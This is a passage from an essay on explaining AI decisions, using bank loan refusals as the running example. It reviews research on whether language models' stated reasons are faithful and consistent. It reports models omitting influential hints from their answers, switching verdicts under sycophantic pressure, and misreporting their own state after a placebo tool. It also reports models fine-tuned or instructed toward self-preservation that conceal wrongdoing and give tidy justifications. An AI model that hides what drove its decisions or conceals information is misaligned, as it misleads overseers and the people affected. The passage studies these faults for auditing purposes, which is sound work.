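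Even an explanation that predicts every decision can be based on the wrong factors. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's output fairly well even though the model never uses race. She believes journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. They approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

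Rudin argues that opaque models, usually defended as more accurate, often are not when the data has meaningful columns, such as incomes and payment records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data, and understanding the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. She also reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these, more than half of the forms will contain an error. She argues that courts still buy the complicated product because no company could make much money from three rules.

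*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that many models are often about equally accurate for the same data, so a developer can look for a readable one among them. It adds that plausible explanations can remove the pressure to look for one, because they lend authority to an unnecessary opaque model.

There are several replies to Rudin. Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a model, such as the formula LIME fits, but not to a counterfactual, which is a single claim that anyone with access to the model can check. Her evidence on accuracy is mainly about data in tables, and she accepts that images are harder. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worry that a duty to explain every decision could make developers reject a more accurate system, and that the extra errors would harm society. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation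 methods for language software, points out that courts may need to explain a model after someone has used it. It also quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is inherently interpretable.

Even though the invented loan model has only one line and two inputs, and anybody can read it, the main reason for the refusal still depends on the choice of reference. A readable model would greatly help a court by removing doubt about what the lender calculated, but it does not determine which reason belongs in a short letter. Rudin's case for readable models still seems strong for credit scoring. A lender that prefers an opaque model should at least have to show how much accuracy it gains.

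### Language models and agents

In principle, much of this also applies to language models. If a bank uses a language model to advise on loans, an investigator can replace "two missed payments" with "one missed payment" in the application and see whether the recommendation changes.

Attribution is harder to apply to text. A loan application in plain English might contain 500 words, and a ranking of those words is not much use to an applicant who wants to know how her income affected the decision. Removing single words can also produce sentences unlike any in the model's training data, so its output for them may reveal little about how it processes normal sentences. Changing a whole fact avoids some of these problems, but the investigator has to think of the right fact to change.

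Language models also choose words partly by chance, so comparing one run before a change to the input with one run after it shows very little. Suppose the model recommends approval in 7 of 20 runs with two missed payments and in 16 of 20 with one. The second missed payment clearly lowers the chance of approval, and the investigator can report by how much, but she cannot claim that it decided this particular case.

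Agents cause a more basic difficulty because their results come from many steps. An agent might misread a payslip at step 3, write down an income of 30 instead of 40, and recommend refusal at step 12. An attribution for step 12 might correctly identify the low income as the main factor. But the applicant's problem is the error at step 3, which an investigator would find by comparing the payslip with the agent's notes in the log.

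*From Features to Actions* (2026) distinguishes explaining a single prediction from explaining a sequence of actions. It compares attribution with explanations based on the record of an agent's run, using two sets of test tasks for agents, and reports a clear difference. Attribution could highlight broad types of behaviour, but the paper argues that explaining agents requires tracing their actions over time.

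Counterfactual tests could in theory find the step that mattered. The investigator would restart the agent from step 3 with the correct income and see whether it still recommended refusal. If she didn't know where the error was, she would have to test many steps, and repeat each test several times because the agent's output can vary by chance. The typical coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions, so testing each action 20 times would take 1,180 partial runs. She would also need a safe copy of every system the agent used, or the agent might send the same emails again.

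Researchers call the general problem trajectory attribution, which means working out which parts of an agent's run led to its outcome. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports that nobody can yet compare the available methods consistently across different kinds of agents. It calls for a common format for labelling the parts of every run, including the user's instructions and the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and memory. Without one, a method that finds the faulty step in one company's agent may be unable to read the log of another's.

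## Reasons that language models give for their answers

A language model can explain its own answer in seconds, without anyone running it hundreds of times or choosing a reference applicant. Suppose a bank's model advises refusing a loan and, when an employee asks why, writes "The applicant's income is irregular". This reason is plausible, because loan officers refuse people with irregular incomes. It is faithful only if the irregular income affected the advice. The employee can judge whether the reason is plausible by reading it, but somebody has to experiment on the model to find out whether it is faithful.

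### Before or after the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at length and in a separate text that the user may never see. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The bank employee, in contrast, asked for an explanation after the model gave its advice.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because it becomes part of the input. An explanation written afterwards comes too late to do this, and the model may produce it from the question and the answer alone, much as an outsider would.

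Reasoning that a model writes before its answer doesn't necessarily cause that answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites two experiments on this. Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted or paraphrased models' reasoning, and found that the models could still reach the correct answer. Boppana and colleagues measured activity inside models, and found that they often settled on an answer early, then kept producing reasoning that no longer affected it.

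### Planting a cue

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by adding a cue that might change its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

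Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues of this kind to show that models' reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, the models disclosed some kinds of cue as little as 25% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got similar results with three small models. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it at least 80% of the time, for every type of cue and set of questions.

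Young gave twelve models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. He searched the reasoning and the visible answer in each of these responses separately for words such as "professor" or "leaked". Such words appeared in the reasoning in 87.8% of the responses, but in the visible answer in only 32.8%. In 11.8% they appeared in neither.

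The models mentioned some influences more openly than others. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both the reasoning and the visible answer. When it was information that the model was not supposed to have, 62.7% mentioned it only in the reasoning. The models also differed greatly from one another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not mention a hint in any of its 819 visible answers, although 93% of its reasoning texts did.

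A customer who sees only the visible answer would therefore often miss an influence that the reasoning mentions, which is a good reason to keep the reasoning in the log. But Young's figures are rough. Words on his list such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint. He also counted every response that matched the hinted wrong answer, and a model might have made some of these mistakes without a hint. The figures are better evidence of a gap between the reasoning and the visible answer than of how often models disclose what influenced them.

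### Asking what would change the answer

An employee could also ask the model what change to the application would have reversed its advice, then make that change and run the model again. If the model writes that it would have recommended approval for an applicant with one missed payment instead of two, but still recommends refusal after that change, its explanation was wrong. The model's answer is a counterfactual explanation, but it is only a prediction, unlike one that search software finds.

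Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used tests of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the data. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, adapted their procedure for ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one of the two tasks, each model had to:

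1. decide whether a film review was positive or negative
2. edit the review as little as possible so that its own verdict would change
3. judge the edited review.

The score was the share of edits that changed the verdict. Larger models did much better, scoring 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but changed the models' verdicts less often. An instruction can therefore make explanations look better to human readers but less accurate, so a company that judges its model's explanations by asking staff whether they sound right could easily choose the wrong instruction.

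An edit that reverses a model's verdict does not necessarily show why the model reached that verdict. A model could turn a bad review into a good one by rewriting it completely, which would not show which words had mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much the edits changed the text and found that most stayed close to the original. But even a small edit shows only that the change is enough to reverse the verdict. If a model adds "I would happily watch it again" to a bad review and its verdict changes, that sentence can't have been a reason for the original verdict, because it wasn't in the original review.

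### Predicting answers to new cases

An explanation that describes how a model decides should help a reader predict the model's next decisions. If a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as a reason, a reader should be better at predicting its conclusion about a similar but younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), partly because Anthropic had written in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether a model's reasoning was faithful.

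In their test, a second model acts as the observer. It sees a case, the first model's answer and a new case that differs in one or two facts. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

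If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%, which means they removed 30% of the observer's errors. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from moral dilemmas and from data about patients, employees, incomes and bank customers. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. Explanations from each of the 18 models helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the observers read the reasoning that came before the answer.

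An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, for example, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. If so, that knowledge adds little, because another model's explanations gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that outsiders could predict most of what people said about their own reactions.

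Explanations misled every observer in about 15% of cases for the worst model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one case, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Because the stated principle was neutral, an observer who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that the victims' sex mattered.

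The average gain from explanations was smallest for these moral dilemmas (6%) and largest for predicting diabetes (43%). But Mayne and colleagues did not find a general tendency for explanations to hide social bias. In predictions of people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading when the new case changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race, sex or age.

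Chance accounts for some of the failures, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated this effect by running two of the models repeatedly. Qwen3-32B's explanations produced a gain of 36%, but an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved 78%, so better explanations could have helped considerably.

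A high gain doesn't prove that an explanation includes the real causes. The explanation may include factors that are only correlated with them, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. The gain is also an average over many cases, so an applicant can't tell from it whether the explanation she received is misleading.

### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested whether models' reasoning fits their answers. They wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems in areas from programming to law. They put the argument at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They used only cases where the argument supported a different conclusion from the model's original reasoning.

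To pass, a model had to meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless the model explicitly identified what it was rejecting and why. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. The twelve models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their reasoning and answers disagreed after the researchers planted the flawed argument. A model might, for example, follow that argument to its conclusion and then give a different answer without comment. The answer could well be correct, but a person checking the reasoning would find an argument for a different answer.

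Models passed 70% of the time on legal questions but only 28% on mathematics and 24% on programming. An extra stage of training that mainly rewarded correct answers also seemed to lower the pass rate. Han and colleagues compared two families of models before and after this training, and the rate fell from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. A likely reason is that these rewards give a model no incentive to keep its reasoning consistent with its answer, although two families are not much evidence.

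The headline figure doesn't mean that half of models' stated reasons are false, because the planted argument was not the model's own and a model can fail the test by doing what most people would call good reasoning. A model that openly points out the mistake and returns to its original conclusion fails, because the planted argument has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer.

### How the test affects the verdict

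These tests detect different faults:

| Test | Fault that it can detect | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue | The explanation omits an influence that the researchers know about | Whether the explanation omits other influences |
| Ask what would change the answer | The suggested change makes no difference | Whether the changed fact was among the original reasons |
| Predict new answers | The explanation misleads a reader about similar cases | Whether it names the real causes or only correlated factors |
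| Plant a mistake in the reasoning | The reasoning and answer contradict each other | Whether the model's usual reasoning produces its answers |

The tests give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves better. Kalyvas and colleagues found that they clearly do. Mayne and colleagues found an improvement with size among smaller models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. In Han's test, the larger Qwen3 model did far better than the smaller one, while the larger gpt-oss model did slightly worse. Hase and Potts (2026) used cues in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* and found that a model with 235 billion parameters scored no better than one with 4 billion.

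Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have relied too heavily on cues to test whether reasoning is faithful. They say reasoning that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can include everything that affected an answer. They replaced reasoning that had failed the cue test with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. In many of their experiments, more than 20% of the reasoning that had failed the cue test passed this one, and in one experiment about 60% did.

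They also had the models answer each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and when the cue was a hidden label or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely helped. The 90% figure is compatible with a low chance of a mention in any single text, and a loan applicant normally gets only one explanation. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%.

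Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning can omit a cue and still have helped to produce the answer. But the omission can still hide discrimination. If a person's nationality changed the decision and the explanation lists only her debts, she can't challenge the use of her nationality, even if the debts also counted. The cue test checks directly for this kind of omission, so it is probably the most relevant of the four tests for a court that suspects discrimination.

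Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, that testing with cues works only on models whose answers the cues change, and that this happens less often with newer models. This may limit the test's use for the most capable models. The test is not obsolete, though, because Hase and Potts's main set of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of general knowledge questions.

The pessimistic and optimistic results can both be right. Cue tests involve influences that a good answer should not depend on, while Mayne's cases mostly involve ordinary ones, such as a patient's symptoms. Models may describe ordinary influences fairly well but leave out improper ones. Young's comparison of professors and leaked answers supports this explanation, but Mayne's finding on race, sex and age is evidence against it, so it remains uncertain.

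Faithfulness scores also depend on the scoring method. Young reports that classifying the same kind of reasoning differently can shift its measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs. It adds that asking for an explanation can itself make a model's answers less accurate. An auditor should therefore run each test several times and ask for explanations the way the bank's staff do.

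### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could use the same experiments to teach models to give better explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed and what it became, and trained a copy of the model to predict both.

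Before training, the model predicted the outcome exactly in only 8.9% of cases. It rarely predicted that its answer would change, although the researchers had chosen questions on which it changed about half the time. After training, a copy of the model was right in 83.4% of cases. A different model of similar size reached only 58.1% after the same training, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself. However, the trained copy was explaining the original, unchanged model rather than itself.

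Hase and Potts instead trained models to write more informative reasoning before they answer. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, works roughly like this when the questions contain cues:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning for the question with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it. It makes up to ten attempts, until the second model predicts correctly.
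4. The researchers train the model to produce reasoning like the successful version and to avoid reasoning like the original.

They scored the result with a measure that penalises both missed influences and false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × (1 − false alarm rate))

The training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. In the set that tested whether one sentence follows from another, the second model at first detected only 12% of the answers that a cue had influenced. After the training, it detected 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

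In one question, a woman who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving asked whether this was morally unacceptable, adding that she thought the answer was no. The model answered "no" both before and after the training. Before it, the reasoning mentioned her opinion but justified the answer by calling the act minor. Afterwards, the reasoning argued that the act was unacceptable, then stated that the model would change its answer to match her view. A simple search for mentions of her opinion could have counted both versions as disclosure, but only the later one makes clear that her opinion decided the answer. The trained model still deferred to her, so its reasoning had become more honest but its answer had not improved.

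This improvement carried over to cues that the model had not seen in training. A smaller model that Hase and Potts trained on general knowledge questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other collections of questions, including ethical and medical ones.

The improvement did not extend much further. When the cue argued against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues that favoured an option. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions without cues, such as asking which item has the least of something instead of the most. The second model's predictions improved by only about two points, and in two of the four sets of questions the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these ordinary questions, or vice versa.

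Li and colleagues' main experiment with hints does not settle the matter either, because its training and test questions came from the same collection and used the same form of hint. They had more success with a model that learned to describe what its internal activity represents. Its descriptions were better than those from simpler methods even for types of activity that were not in its training. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues had recommended the stricter test of training a model on one kind of explanation and checking whether other kinds improve. The failure to transfer between cues and ordinary questions suggests that models trained with current methods would not reliably pass it.

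A bank could therefore probably train its model to disclose influences the bank has anticipated, such as a manager's opinion in the file. It would have less reason to trust the model's explanations when nobody anticipated the influence. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous experiments when the stakes are high. For the applicant with the irregular income, the bank could rerun the model with her income changed to a regular one.

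## Whether the same case gets the same account

A bank that reruns its model to check a stated reason needs to know how much the model's output varies when nothing about the application has changed. Human decisions vary too, as the insurer's underwriters showed, but a bank can put one application to a model hundreds of times and measure the variation. "Consistency" can mean four different things here, and a system can have one without the others:

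| What should stay the same | How to test it | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, for the same input | Submit one application many times | The model refuses the applicant in the morning and approves her in the afternoon |
| The reasons, for the same decision | Ask many times why the model refused her | The model always refuses her, but names her income in one answer and her debts in the next |
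| The reasons, for like cases | Submit two applications that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a name | Two applicants with identical finances receive different reasons |
| The account, whoever asks and in whatever words | Have several people ask, some neutrally and some with leading questions | The applicant reads that her income was decisive, and an auditor who suspects her debts reads that they were |

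The accounts given to an applicant and a regulator can differ in length and detail and still be consistent, as long as they don't contradict each other.

### Why a language model's answers vary

The most familiar cause of inconsistent accounts is random sampling. The software that picks each token has a setting called temperature, which controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should always produce the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

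For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

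The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds the result to 1,240.

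A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. To save time, its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though not on what the other requests say.

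Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the same idea slowed SGLang, a program for running language models, by about 34% on average. SGLang also lets the user set a seed, a number that determines the random choices, so that answers are repeatable even at higher temperatures.

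These fixes work only if the input is identical. Different wording can change the answer, and so can anything else the model receives, such as earlier messages, standing instructions and descriptions of its tools. Developers also replace models with new versions, so an applicant who complains in June about a refusal in March may get her explanation from a model that wasn't used in the decision.

### Calculating agreement

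Suppose an auditor asks a system 20 times for the main reason for one refusal. It names irregular income 14 times, high debts four times and a short credit history twice. To measure the agreement, she can compare every answer with every other answer and calculate the share of comparisons that match:

agreement = (14 × 13 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (20 × 19) = 196 ÷ 380 ≈ 0.52

Each of the 14 answers that name income matches 13 others, and matches for the other reasons are counted the same way. Two of the 20 answers picked at random therefore have about a 52% chance of naming the same reason. The auditor could also report that the system gave its most common reason 70% of the time, which sounds better but describes the same answers.

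She first has to decide which answers count as the same. If the four answers had said "unstable earnings" instead of "high debts", she might reasonably group them with irregular income. The agreement would then be (18 × 17 + 2 × 1) ÷ 380, or about 0.81.

The reasons may all be true even when agreement is low. If the applicant's income and debts were each enough for a refusal, and the system sometimes named one and sometimes the other, each account would be true but incomplete.

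High agreement doesn't prove that a reason is true, either, because the formula only compares the answers with one another. Suppose the system refused the applicant because of her college's default rate but names irregular income all 20 times. The agreement is (20 × 19) ÷ (20 × 19) = 1.0, even though the reason is false every time.

A bank could reach 1.0 by fixing the seed, without improving anything. The system that gave three reasons would then always give the same one, possibly credit history, which it otherwise names in only two of 20 attempts. An auditor should therefore ask how much the answers varied before the bank fixed the seed.

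Consistent errors also occur in real tests. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to select genes that met a statistical threshold. They made nearly the same selection on every run, but some of these selections had little or no overlap with the list from a standard statistical program.

### Asking the same question again

Reasons can vary widely even when decisions don't. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four language models check personnel documents, such as performance reviews, that another model had written. The checking models answered yes-or-no questions about each document and justified each answer. Over repeated runs, they gave the same yes or no more than 99% of the time. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala used software to extract the main evidence from each, such as a number or a quotation, and group justifications with matching evidence.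 He then calculated the share of runs in the largest group, which would be 70% for the auditor's 20 answers.

This share was as low as 19% for questions that required counting, such as whether a review had no more than 200 words. The models kept giving the same verdict but supported it with different word counts. The share ranged from 35% to 83% for questions about tone and style, and was above 90% for questions about whether the document contained a particular item.

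Shergadwala's measure is strict, since it treats counts of 155 and 156 words as different reasons even though both support the same verdict. But a document has only one word count under a given counting rule, so most of the conflicting numbers must have been wrong. A reader who saw only one justification would have no reason to doubt its number. Shergadwala recommends leaving anything countable to ordinary software, which seems obviously right.

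Some of the variation in reasons is only variation in wording. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY had language models match invented clients with financial advisers and name the three facts about the client that had mattered most. When given the same case again, the models changed an average of 93% of the three positions if they could use their own words, but only 24% if they had to choose from a list of 18 facts. A list prevents "wants to retire early" and "retirement plans" from counting as different reasons, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become more consistent about what mattered.

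Pawar and colleagues then tested whether the reasons the models chose from the list were the right ones. For eight models and 100 clients, they changed one fact at a time and recorded how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of the responses, at least one unnamed fact made more difference than the weakest of the three facts the model had named. Some of these cases probably arose by chance, because there were 15 unnamed facts and only three trials for each. The models showed a more systematic bias in a second task, where they rated the risk of messages to a chatbot. They most often named attempts to get around the chatbot's rules, but requests for something harmful affected their ratings more. A supervisor who relied on these explanations would get a consistent but misleading picture of what drove the ratings.

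Calculated explanations have a similar problem. SHAP, a widely used set of methods for estimating Shapley values, often works from random samples because exact values take too long to calculate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that two SHAP runs on the same model and the same refused credit applicant can highlight different factors. Using a condensed set of reference applicants made the results more stable, but they could then differ sharply from those with the full set.

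### Rewording the question and changing the person

Estimates of how much wording affects a model's answers vary widely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. Random sampling was switched off, and every rewording was checked to make sure it kept the meaning. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting answers, and the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong.

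*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found much less variation. Five families of recent models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten moral dilemmas when the researchers reworded them. With only ten dilemmas, the true rate for any one model could differ by about 20 percentage points. The study also compared only two wordings of each dilemma, and conflicts are more likely to appear in a larger set. The two results are therefore compatible, but a bank can't use either to estimate the rate for its own applications.

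The same moral study tested models on ten groups of three dilemmas, and the dilemmas within each group differed only in a person's demographic details. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three groups and GPT-5.5 in two. With extended reasoning, each was inconsistent in one. The Claude and Gemini models were inconsistent in one group with or without it. The measure doesn't show which person received the harsher verdict, and the numbers are so small that the improvement with reasoning could be due to chance.

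These experiments compared verdicts rather than reasons, but inconsistent verdicts on similar cases also make the reasons suspect. If a bank's model refuses one applicant "because of irregular income" and approves another with the same income and a different name, the stated reason can't be the whole explanation unless the difference was due to chance. The bank can test for that by running each application many times.

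### Answers that please the person asking

A model's account of its actions can depend on who asks for it, because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Researchers have linked sycophancy to training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. An auditor who suggests a reason for an action might get that reason back, which would look like confirmation.

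The strongest evidence comes from *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of verdicts under pressure by researchers at Meta. They tested nine models on tasks such as judging whether a text was toxic or whether a person had written it. They first measured how often verdicts changed without any new information, by repeating the question, adding a random string of characters to the instructions, or swapping the order of two arguments. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average across these tests.

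The researchers then challenged the verdicts with scripted objections, such as a counterargument or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. The models changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts. When another language model wrote the objections and adapted them to the replies, the models changed between 62% and 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model when the researchers only repeated questions, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Asking a model the same neutral question 20 times therefore poorly predicts how it will respond to a hostile one.

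Where the researchers knew the correct answer, models that changed their verdict under questioning moved away from it far more often than towards it. Questioning can lead a model to correct a wrong verdict, but it could also produce the false testimony that cross-examination is supposed to expose.

These rates are probably higher than a bank would see in ordinary use, because the researchers chose items on which models were likely to be uncertain and ran the OpenAI and Claude models without extended reasoning. They did not ask the models to explain a past decision, but models that change correct verdicts so easily would probably change their reasons too.

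The form of the question also affects the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's opinion strongly affects a model's answers, while her claims of expertise have almost no effect. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models responded more sycophantically to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. An auditor should therefore prefer "What was the main reason for the refusal?" to "I think you refused her because of her debts". She should also start a new conversation for each attempt, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and log the exact wording of her questions with the replies.

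A model may not reveal in its explanation that it was trying to please the user. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested models with planted hints. The models followed hints about what the user wanted 45.5% of the time, more than any other type, but their reasoning acknowledged such hints only 43.6% of the time.

Suggestion can also come from the software around an agent. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a program that rejected every attempt. At each step, the models rated their own strain from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing the model's "processing strain" but did nothing. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool had a smaller effect or none. In two of the four models, the effect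 persisted even with instructions that such language was cosmetic and that the model should report only on its progress.

Nobody knows whether these ratings describe anything inside the model, and Szeider's argument doesn't depend on the answer. A supervisor who used the ratings to judge how the task was going would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.

### Changing the training or the instructions

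The owner of a system can change its accounts much more thoroughly than a questioner can. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) showed this by fine-tuning three fairly small models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Their method leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter.

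For each model, they trained one adapter on ordinary rules about fairness and cheating, from a dataset based on Reddit discussions. They trained another on cynical versions of the same rules, written by GPT-5 mini, that justified behaviour as protecting oneself or one's reputation. The original model and the two adapted versions then faced 100 dilemmas. In half of them, an AI assistant discovered a secret that its user was keeping from a partner, and in the rest, an AI administrator discovered favouritism at work. Each version had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information, and give its reasons.

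Each version answered under three sets of standing instructions. One was neutral, one required honesty and fairness, and one required loyalty to the user and self-preservation, even if that meant lying. The researchers classified a sample of the reasons by hand without knowing which version had produced them.

Under neutral instructions, the original LLaMA model mostly cited rules (40%) or moral principles (40%), while the cynical version gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time. The instructions affected the models' reasons at least as much as the training did. When told to be honest, all three versions cited moral principles every time. When told to be loyal, the original model gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time, without any fine-tuning.

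The choices changed along with the reasons. In one dilemma, executives had interfered with an investigation. The original LLaMA model chose to reveal this and gave transparency as its reason. The cynical version chose to say that the investigation had found no problems, to avoid damage to the company's reputation.

The training had a less clear effect on the other models. Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons after the cynical training, about 70% under neutral instructions. Pixtral shifted towards self-interest, but many of its answers were incoherent even before any training. The percentages are rough because the hand-classified sample contained only 20 answers for each combination of version and instructions, so 85% means 17 answers. The paper is unclear about which choice was safe, since it describes concealment as the safety goal when setting out the dilemmas but later treats openness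 as the safe default. This affects how bad the cynical version's behaviour looks, but not the finding that the same model gave different accounts in different configurations.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that readers can at least tell something is wrong when a justification is vague or contradictory. The cynical versions tended to state a rule clearly and act on it. In a separate test of 1,819 cases, 63.4% of the cynical LLaMA model's answers went against the accepted norm but gave a rule that fitted the action. The AI judges that scored these answers often disagreed on whether the two fitted, so the exact figure is doubtful. Still, a forum that checks only whether an account is internally consistent could easily accept one of these answers.

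The researchers treat the system as a "proxy actor" whose reasons a forum can examine, but they do not claim that those reasons reveal how it reached its choice. A record that names only "LLaMA-3.2-11B" would not identify what produced an account, because it leaves out the adapter and the instructions. A lender could also instruct a model to cite payment history in every refusal letter, which would make the letters consistent regardless of what caused the refusals.

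### When the model is no longer available

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A bank reviewing an old refusal could have the same problem. It would still have the log, including any reasons the model gave at the time, but nobody could rerun the model with a different income to test those reasons.

If the bank asked the model's successor to explain the refusal, it would be like asking a new employee why her predecessor had refused someone. Her explanation might be sensible and even correct, but she would lack some of the information her predecessor could provide. Similarly, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, a different model was much worse than a copy of the original at predicting the effect of hints. Running altered applications through the successor would show only how the successor decides.

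To repeat the original run exactly, somebody would have to preserve all of the following:

| What to preserve | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters and any adapter | A different version may decide differently or give different reasons |
| The standing instructions, the conversation and the descriptions of tools | Each is part of the input and can change the account |
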